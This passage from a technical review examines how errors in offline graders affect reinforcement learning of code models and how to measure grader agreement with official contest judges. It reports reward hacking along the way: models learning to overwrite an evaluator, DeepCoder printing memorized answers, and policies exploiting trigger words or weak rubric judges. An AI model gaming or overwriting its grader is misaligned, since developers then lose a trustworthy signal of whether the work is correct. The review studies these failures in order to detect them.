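DAPO makes this exposure worse in one respect, because it drops groups in which all the rewards are equal, which offer nothing to learn from. If there are 100 problems that the policy can't solve and 100 that it solves half the time, almost all of the second hundred survive the filter. About 34 of the first hundred also survive, because the evaluator accepted some of the wrong programs written for them. About a quarter of the problems in the update then reward only wrong programs.

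Another variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. A lone accepted program then gets an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for one in an evenly split group. The ratio between them drops from 2.65 to 1.75, so a single false acceptance on a hard problem carries less weight.

### Problems that fall silent

False rejections can keep the policy from learning on hard problems. If one of eight programs is correct and the evaluator rejects it, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from its only success. To a developer watching the rewards, the problem would look too hard for the model.

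This could happen often on the more than 4,000 CodeContests problems whose tests reject almost every correct program. Even if four of the eight rollouts in each group were correct and each correct one had a 10% chance of passing, the tests would reject all four in about two thirds of the groups. Wang and colleagues consider such problems unusable for training.

A grader that accepts every program also removes the training signal. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset of coding problems with tests. The rewards soon approached 1, the advantages fell to almost 0, and the model hardly changed. The team attributes this to false acceptances, but problems that were too easy would have the same effect. The team's remedy doesn't distinguish between the two explanations because it removed both easy problems and problems with few tests.

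In RobustTests, Zhang and colleagues give partial credit to keep some training signal when a faulty test rejects a correct program. A program gets a reward of 1.1 for passing every test and −0.1 for passing none. If it passes only some, its reward is a tenth of the fraction it passes. A correct program that fails one faulty test and passes the other 39 gets only 0.0975, but that may still be the highest reward in its group.

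Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the difference. If the other seven programs each pass 20 tests and earn 0.05, the program with 0.0975 gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only one accepted. This helps if the failed test was invalid, but if the test was valid, the policy is pushed just as strongly toward a wrong program.

Partial credit raised scores on the LiveCodeBench benchmark by 0.6 points with the RobustTests suites, 0.9 with CodeContests+, and 1.2 with a version of RobustTests that skipped the validators. The gain was largest with the suites that had the most invalid tests, as one would expect if partial credit mainly compensates for false rejections. Changing the scale from 0.1 to other values between 0.05 and 0.20 made little difference, which also makes sense because the division cancels the scale in groups where every program passes some tests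 but not all.

### Training the same model on different tests

Five teams have compared training a model with their own new test suite to training with older tests, and all five got a better model with the new tests. None reports repeating its training runs, so it isn't clear how much the scores would vary by chance. The table gives the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved in a single attempt.

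| New tests against old | Model and algorithm | Old tests | New tests | Same training problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ against CodeContests | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO | 95.8% easy, 78.6% medium, 32.9% hard | 96.5% easy, 81.2% medium, 34.0% hard | Apparently, but the new tests' accuracy helped select them |
| HardTests against TACO | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 36.95% | 39.42% | Yes |
| CodeHacker's tests against CodeContests+ | Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 43.9% | 46.7% | Unclear |
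| RobustTests against CodeContests+ | Qwen3-32B, GRPO | 65.4% | 67.8% | Yes |
| Themis against TACO | Four Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 17.9% to 18.7% | 18.6% to 20.1% | No, fewer with the new tests |

In the CodeContests+ paper, Wang and colleagues state that both training runs used identical problems and that they trained on the subset where the new tests had a TPR and TNR of at least 0.9. Both statements can be true if the run with the old tests also used that subset. In that case, they selected problems on which the new tests are accurate, without requiring the old tests to be accurate too. The comparison then shows the combined gain from having better tests and knowing their error rates. The scores average 15 answers per problem, which reduces random variation from sampling answers but not from training.

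The HardTests comparison by He and colleagues comes closest to changing only the tests. Both runs used the same set of about 5,000 problems, the same settings, and 32 rollouts per problem. The team chose the checkpoint with the highest validation reward from the first 100 steps of each run and tested it on 105 problems in C++.

Before training, the model solved 38.48% of these problems in a single attempt. Training on TACO's tests lowered this to 36.95%, and training on HardTests raised it to 39.42%, or about one more problem out of 105 than before training. The gain from HardTests was larger with ten attempts per problem. The model then solved 68 problems after training on HardTests and 60 after training on TACO's tests, compared with 59 before training.

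The team doesn't report how many problems each model solved that the other missed, and the strength of the evidence from the eight-problem gap depends on those counts. If the HardTests model solved eight problems that the TACO model missed, and the TACO model solved none that the HardTests model missed, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. If the counts were 14 and six, chance would produce it about 12% of the time. Neither percentage accounts for variation between training runs.

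Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests how large that variation might be. They fine-tuned the same model on its own solutions to 4,989 problems, using solutions that HardTests accepted, solutions that it rejected, or a random mix. The resulting models solved 36.0%, 34.0% and 32.75% of the test problems in one attempt, respectively. Grading quality can't easily explain why rejected solutions worked better than a mix that included accepted ones, so differences of a point or so may well be noise.

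In CodeHacker, Shi and colleagues tested their models on 287 AtCoder problems. Their percentages for each difficulty level work out to 122 problems solved before training, 126 after training on CodeContests+ and 134 after training on the improved tests. With five attempts, the totals are 153, 157 and 163. The team also repaired validators and checkers, so the gain can't be attributed to the added attacks alone. The paper calls the new training data an "augmented subset" and doesn't make clear whether the baseline run used the same problems.

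Each model solved about 30 more problems with five attempts per problem than with one. This would happen if each model had about 60 problems that it solves half the time. In that case, chance alone would typically make two equally good models differ by five or six problems with one attempt per problem, so a gap of eight is weak evidence that one is better.

**RobustTests.** Zhang and colleagues report a headline gain of three points, from 65.4% to 68.4%, but this includes the effect of partial-credit rewards. With rewards of only 0 and 1, the new tests account for a gain of 2.4 points.

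They also trained with three other suites on the same problems, with about 40 tests each. The scores were 65.75% with tests that a language model wrote directly, 65.25% with their own version of HardTests, and 66.21% with CodeContests-O. These scores and the CodeContests+ score are all within a point of each other, even though He and colleagues had found that directly written inputs were far worse than full HardTests suites at catching wrong programs.

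The choice of problems may explain the near tie. The team kept only problems that the model solved in 20% to 90% of attempts, according to the CodeContests+ tests. This filter removed many of the hard problems where a lone false acceptance gets the maximum advantage, and all problems where the tests reject every attempt, so test quality might have mattered more without it.

About 10% of the tests in the winning suite were still invalid. If these were spread evenly, each problem would have four, and an all-or-nothing reward would often deny credit to correct programs. The model improved with that reward anyway, so the invalid tests are probably concentrated in some problems or harmless to most programs.

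**Themis.** Ye and colleagues found gains of 0.6 to 1.4 points for all four models they trained, which makes it less likely that a single lucky run explains the result. Training on TACO's original tests had already raised the scores by 2.8 to 8.0 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the new tests. The new dataset also had fewer problems, because the team cleaned it and couldn't generate tests for some of them.

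The paper reports an average of 56.7 over three benchmarks for the basic Qwen2.5 model, but the scores it lists average 53.9. The new tests therefore raise that average by 1.2 points, not 4.0.

The new tests made a bigger difference on KodCode, where the original tests gave almost no signal. A model trained on the filtered problems with the original tests solved 17.5% of LiveCodeBench, and one trained with the tests from Themis solved 19.4%.

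Zhang's experiment on short Python tasks, described in the previous section, suggests the opposite. According to Gupta and Joshi, weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tasks differed by only 0.20. One reason may be that the tests were less faulty than they looked. When Zhang inspected programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite, only about half were wrong.

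Better tests probably help, but by a few points at most in these settings. All five teams evaluated their own test suites, and a team whose new tests had made no difference would have had less reason to publish. Repeated runs would be more informative than another single comparison. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model graded mathematics and five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed.

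### How much noise training can tolerate

Studies seem to disagree about how much noise in verifiable rewards harms training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) each reach the conclusion stated in their title. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to differences in the kinds of errors each team tested.

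Rad and colleagues tested random errors by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipping the rewards at chosen rates, regardless of the program. As their equation predicts, the model improved when J was above 0, stopped learning at 0 and got worse below 0. It scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. That order fits the phi values above, because the model failed on most problems.

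The theory, summarized as "rate, not fate", is that random errors delay learning without changing the performance the model eventually reaches. In practice, training stops after a fixed budget, in this case two passes through the data, so a delayed model ends with a lower score.

Their equation also shows why the last mistakes are hard to remove. With a perfect evaluator, the share of wrong programs eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. Any constant rate of false rejections slows this to 1/t. When nearly all programs pass, a rare failure gets a very large negative advantage. A perfect evaluator gives this penalty only to wrong programs, but one that makes false rejections gives it mostly to correct programs, because they make up most of the failures by then. False acceptances don't have this effect late in training, since few wrong programs remain.

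Reversing every verdict on some problems harms training less than reversing individual verdicts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tested both, using unit tests as rewards. With up to 15% of problems reversed, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the run with no reversals. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Group-normalized advantages help explain the difference. When all eight programs are wrong, reversing all eight verdicts gives eight equal rewards, and the policy still learns nothing. If each verdict instead has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong program is rewarded.

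Reinforcement learning can also tolerate reversed rewards on whole problems, but this depends heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi summarize mathematics experiments in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for every answer to 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4.

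The training setup also matters. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. They had left out clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring it recovered about 6 points.

Most errors by contest graders repeat across rollouts, though some are random, such as time-outs on a busy machine. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested errors closer to the repeating kind by replacing correct reference answers in mathematics with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Training then rewards a mistake that the model already tends to make, as a faulty reference solution can in a programming contest.

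The model's score fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the training data grew, and training on only wrong answers lowered it by 9.0 points on MATH-500. Algorithms designed to make training more stable did no better than plain GRPO. The team says some earlier studies found that training tolerated noise because their noisy datasets contained correct labels. This is easy to overlook, since 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in the first version of the team's own data were correct.

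Systematic false rejections also harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that mathematics graders had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Fixing these errors raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46.

The worst results come from errors that a policy can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks with a grader that also accepted any response containing a certain word. When that word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean grader. When the trigger was starting the response with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it before training. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because correct answers brought more reward. The rescanning programs in the earlier example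 likewise displaced the correct ones because they received more reward.

In coding, the most direct way to exploit a grader is to overwrite it. Wu and colleagues gave a small model, Phi-4-mini, an evaluator that it could overwrite. The model eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, models learned a similar trick through reinforcement learning alone in only two of eight runs. Whether a policy finds such a flaw can therefore depend on chance, so one run without exploitation doesn't show that a grader is safe.

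Weak contest tests fall between random errors and these triggers. They always accept the same mistakes, but a policy may have no simple way to produce those mistakes on every problem. Zhang's small models never seemed to find such a way, but DeepCoder did by printing memorized answers.

Moya and colleagues propose a correction for grading errors that a policy has started to exploit. They check whether some responses are actually correct and add the results to the update. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the false rewards, the policy becomes less likely to produce wrong responses that the grader accepts and more likely to produce correct ones. In their experiments, which included a language model, checking only some of the responses was enough to produce both effects.

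## The argument for measuring agreement, and how to do it

That correction depends on outside checks of correctness, but most laboratories that describe their contest graders report no check against official verdicts. The argument that they should run one has four premises:

1. Training makes the policy better at passing the offline evaluator, whether or not the official judge would agree.
2. Neither the number of tests nor the way developers made them shows how far offline verdicts are from official ones.
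3. Training can favor programs that pass only because of this gap.
4. Developers can get official verdicts for a sample of programs, outside the training loop, at modest cost.

If all four hold, a developer who wants programs that official judges accept has a reason to measure agreement and the means to do it.

### Official judges make mistakes too

Training improves the offline verdicts a model's programs receive, since those verdicts are the reward. But a critic can ask why it matters that offline verdicts differ from official ones when official judges also accept wrong programs.

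In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often AtCoder accepts wrong programs. For each of 106 problems, they gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the problem statement and one correct solution, and had it write tests without seeing the official ones. These tests exposed 589 wrong programs among 20,375 that AtCoder had accepted, or 2.9%. Adding tests from four other agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4%.

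This error is small compared with that of the evaluator in the earlier example, where 31% of the rewarded programs were wrong. The official tests were also still better overall, because they rejected 1,136 programs that Codex's tests missed. For slow programs, unlike for wrong answers, the official limit is the only standard, because the problem setters choose how slow is too slow. Xie and colleagues left time-outs out of their bug counts for this reason.

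The objection does hold for an evaluator that is already close to the official judge. If the evaluator rejects 3% of officially accepted programs, all of those rejections could be right, and raising its TPR would then make it worse. Checking whether they are right requires inspecting the rejected programs.

### Code coverage and test counts as substitutes

Code coverage is easy to measure and needs no official verdicts, but it may be a poor guide to how many bugs a test suite catches. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines this using over 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for Java methods with known bugs. The correlation between coverage and the share of bugs caught was typically below 0.2 among suites from a single model, and it stayed below 0.5 when all the models were pooled. The number of tests was also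 only weakly related to bug detection.

Coverage figures can also leave out test suites that fail to run. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), suites written by DeepSeek models covered close to 100% of lines when they ran, but they didn't run for 75% to 93% of the classes.

Both proxies have some use. Coverage was more informative for comparing one model's tests with another's, at least when the models wrote their tests from correct code. Test counts are informative when the tests come from the same generator. In CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues got more usable problems with each increase from 25 to 98 tests. But counts can mislead when the generators differ, as the larger but less accurate CodeContests suites showed. Even knowing which suite a developer used isn't enough to determine how well it agrees with official verdicts, since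 published TPRs for HardTests range from 68% to 98%.

### Learning tolerates some errors

Training can exploit a gap between the evaluator and the official verdict, as when DeepCoder printed memorized answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines when this happens. Its grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each of 64 prompts, so the rate of false acceptance stayed constant. The experiment varied only how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. The more prompts shared it, the more the policy exploited it, at every learning rate where training converged. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect, so what the policy learned on one prompt must have carried over to others.

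This suggests that the same fault repeated across many contest problems is worse than an equal number of unrelated faults. If most of a dataset's test suites stop at small inputs, a model can earn reward on most problems by writing simple, slow programs.

The objection to measuring agreement is that models often learn despite evaluator errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the average loss with 20% of groups reversed was under one point, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The paper also notes that its noise does not model blind spots that persist throughout training.

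Zhang's experiment is a better objection because it used real weak tests, which always accept the same wrong programs. The loss on held-out tasks was probably no more than 0.75 points. The objection seems to hold for small models on short tasks over a few hundred steps.

That finding doesn't hold everywhere. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used language models to judge answers against lists of criteria. With a weak judge, about 39% of newly credited criteria were credited wrongly early in training, and this share rose by about 25 points by the end for policies of three sizes. Judges are easier to mislead than tests, so the result may not apply to contests. But a developer with a large model, a long run and an unmeasured grader doesn't know which of these two experiments the run will resemble.

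### Waiting for the final evaluation

A developer could skip measuring agreement and test the finished model on the official judge. That test is enough to decide whether to release the model, whatever the grader's error rates.

It is less useful for getting a better model. By then the developer has used the computing budget, and a disappointing score doesn't show whether the tests, the checker, the sandbox or something unrelated to grading was at fault. The best version of the model may also have come earlier in training. In the experiment with rubric judges, the policy trained on the weak judge peaked at step 200 according to a panel of stronger judges, while the one trained on the strong judge was still improving at the end.

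Training logs can't replace outside labels either. Moya and colleagues give an example in which three different rules for what counts as correct fit the same training record. Correctness changes differently over training under each rule, and nothing the grader recorded shows which of these changes actually happened.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids the problem by using tasks where an exact grader exists. It trains a policy on flawed graders while the exact one scores every rollout, so any divergence between them is visible at each step. Contest developers can't send every rollout to an official judge, but they can send a sample. Between official samples, they can rescore the rollouts with graders that the policy has never trained on, as suggested in *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robot policies.

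### Lawful sources of official verdicts

Platform rules are the main objection to the claim that official labels are practical to obtain, but some sources avoid this problem. Public datasets of old submissions already include verdicts, although the programs were written by people rather than models. Some contests publish their tests. A site may also agree to help. Luogu, a Chinese judging site, gave He and colleagues permission to crawl and use its data.

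Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show how to use published tests in *Beyond the Verdict*. The USA Computing Olympiad releases problem statements, tests and solutions, but no validators or checkers. For 39 problems from 2026, the team had experienced competitors write validators, and checkers for the six problems with several right answers. The team then ran programs by five language models and five people on the official tests. They kept only the programs that got their original scores again, and used several runs to make sure that chance did not change the verdicts. This left 900 labeled programs, a third of them accepted.

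A developer can label fresh programs from the policy in the same way. The offline tests for these problems should come from the same process as the tests for all other problems, without using the official data. Otherwise, the study would measure a better evaluator than the one that gives the rewards.

The objection still holds for problems whose tests are secret. The only way to get an official verdict on a new program for a Codeforces problem is to submit it, and a developer without permission to submit hundreds of programs has to assume that agreement measured on contests with published tests carries over.

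### Drawing the sample

The developer should stop changing the evaluator before sampling. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how changes to an AI assistant at Meta would affect its use. A raw classifier score reached an F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 75.8% on data that included their development data, but only 34.3% on experiments that ran after they had frozen their method. Their full method, which adds calibration, fell only from 82.9% to 81.1%, and the first set of results could not have shown that it would hold up so much better.

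The right held-out data depends on what the developer tuned. A time-limit multiplier applies to every problem, so the developer needs to evaluate it on problems that weren't used to choose it. For tests written to break particular programs, the developer needs to evaluate them on new programs for the same problems, as explained earlier.

The sample should cover every difficulty level and programming language used in training, and include enough wrong answers and time-outs to estimate an agreement rate for each. Deng and colleagues also spread their rejected programs across five bands of official scores, from programs that fail most tests to those that fail only a few, and chose programs with different structures. Overall rates from such a sample need to be reweighted to match the mix of programs the policy writes.

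Each program should run offline several times under the same load as in training. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of model-written graders, counts "no valid decision" separately from acceptance and rejection, and contest graders should do the same. Suppose a grader with a TPR of 98% and a TNR of 95% crashes on a random 5% of programs and records each crash as a rejection. Its TPR falls to 93.1% and its TNR rises to 95.3%. Without a separate count, rejections caused by crashes look like rejections caused by faulty tests.

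### How many programs to submit

To estimate a rate r to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the usual approximation for the number of independent programs is

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

Estimating a TNR of about 95% to within 2 points requires about 456 officially rejected programs (3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0004).

| Expected rate | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 864 | 3,457 |
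| 95% | 456 | 1,825 |
| 98% | 188 | 753 |

If the policy gets 10% of its programs right, a random sample of 507 contains about 456 rejected programs and only 51 accepted ones. Only the accepted programs can be used to estimate the true positive rate (TPR), so if the TPR is near 98%, its margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

The formula fails when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is q, the chance of seeing no errors in n programs is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 300 programs and an error rate of 1%, this is 4.9%. So if an evaluator rejects all 300 officially rejected programs, its rate of false acceptance is probably below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of programs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. Xie and colleagues had people review a sample of their AtCoder findings, and none of the 202 used for the estimate was mistaken. The quick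 rule gives an upper limit of 1.5%, and the more cautious formula they used gives 1.87%.

Developers can measure agreement with fewer submissions by choosing programs according to their offline verdicts, which they already have. Suppose the evaluator has accepted 1,430 of the policy's last 10,000 programs and rejected the other 8,570. The developer submits 300 from each group to the official judge, which rejects 94 of the 300 that passed offline and accepts 1 of the 300 that failed.

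Scaled up to the full groups, the sample's errors come to about 448 false acceptances and 29 false rejections, which gives a TNR of 95.0% and a TPR of 97.2%. Without the scaling, the TNR would be 76%, because programs that passed offline make up half the sample but only a seventh of the policy's output. The margin of error on the TNR is about 0.8 points, compared with 2 points for 456 rejected programs chosen at random.

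The TPR is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 86% to almost 100%. Each sampled program that failed offline represents almost 29 others, so a second false rejection would have lowered the TPR to 94.5%. Old human submissions that the official judge accepted can narrow the interval for human programs, but not for programs written by the policy.

The 600 submissions are about 0.1% of the 512,000 verdicts that a thousand training steps would need.

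### Programs from the same problem

These calculations assume that every program is independent evidence, but grading errors cluster by problem. Suppose 5% of problems have test suites that accept every wrong program. A sample of 300 wrong programs from 10 problems would include none of these problems 60% of the time, and the developer would then conclude that false acceptances are rarer than 1%. A sample of 300 wrong programs from 300 problems would almost certainly include at least one.

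Statisticians describe this with a design effect, the factor by which clustering shrinks the useful size of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of programs per problem and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the grader is either right on all of a problem's programs or wrong on all of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among groups of eight answers graded by mathematics checkers, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. If contest graders had the same correlation, the design effect for eight programs per problem would be 4.7. The 456 programs would then provide as much information as about 97 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 2 points to 4.3.

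*ScaleBox* (2026), which describes a grading system, tested model-written checkers on 260 incorrect programs from 27 problems. The best TNR was 88.5%. Its 95% interval would be about 84% to 92% if the programs were independent, but roughly 79% to 98% if results for programs from the same problem had a correlation of 0.53.

Zhang audited 2,821 programs counted as wrongly rewarded and found that 47.6% were really wrong. Treating the programs as independent gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Zhang instead resampled whole tasks, which gave an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%, about as wide as 66 independent programs would give.

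The best way to estimate a single overall agreement rate is to test one program from each of many problems. Finding the problems with bad tests takes many programs per problem, and old submissions are usually the only practical source of that many.

### Reviewing the disagreements

Someone has to inspect the programs on which the two judges disagree, and the AtCoder audit suggests an order for the checks. Xie and colleagues first reran each program to see whether the failure repeated. They then required a validator written from the problem statement alone to accept the input. Finally, they took the expected output from eight accepted solutions and used simple brute-force programs to settle disputes.

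The first findings weren't reliable enough to use unchanged, because almost a fifth of the apparent bugs were mistakes by the auditors. Of 729 repeatable failures, the team withdrew 125 because most of a larger group of accepted programs agreed with the supposedly wrong one. All but two of the 125 came from a single problem. Another 15 failures were rounding differences.

Written rules help, but revising them can change the result. Zhang's reviewers had to separate wrong programs from faulty tests, invalid inputs and time-outs. As they revised their rules, the share of programs they judged wrong fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%. Zhang published all three figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on judgment.

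Reviewers should also check some programs on which the judges agree. If both accept the same wrong program, it never appears among the disagreements.

### What to publish in place of "strong correlation"

A useful report on a contest grader would build on the start-and-end error rates that Gupta and Joshi recommend, and would contain the following.

| What to publish | Why |
|---|---|
| The four counts of offline and official verdicts, and the number of problems | Readers can calculate any measure themselves |
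| TPR and TNR, with intervals that treat each problem as a cluster | Programs for one problem share errors |
| Precision at the policy's current success rate | The TPR and TNR alone don't determine it |
| The same rates by difficulty, language and type of official verdict | An average can hide a weak group |
| Averages over programs and over problems | They can differ greatly |
| Programs with changing verdicts or none | These point to the sandbox |
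| Causes found in manual review | Some disagreements are official errors |
| Who wrote the programs, how the developer chose them, and the versions of the tests, checkers, compilers and limits | Rates apply only to that evaluator and those programs |

The choice of average is easy to overlook. Zhang's 47.6% counts every program equally, but counting every task equally gives 80.8%.

A correlation between model scores can accompany these figures but can't replace them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) compared tasks it had flagged as exploitable with leaderboard results. Unconfirmed flags did about as well on this check as random ones, and the paper concludes that a leaderboard correlation alone can't validate an audit.

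For the invented study of 600 programs, assuming each came from a different held-out problem, two sentences could replace "strong correlation": "The official judge rejected 94 of the 300 programs that passed offline and accepted 1 of the 300 that failed. When the sample is weighted to match the policy's output, the true negative rate is 95.0% (94.2% to 95.8%), the true positive rate is 97.2% (86% to 99.9%), and the official judge accepts 69% of rewarded programs (63% to 74%)."
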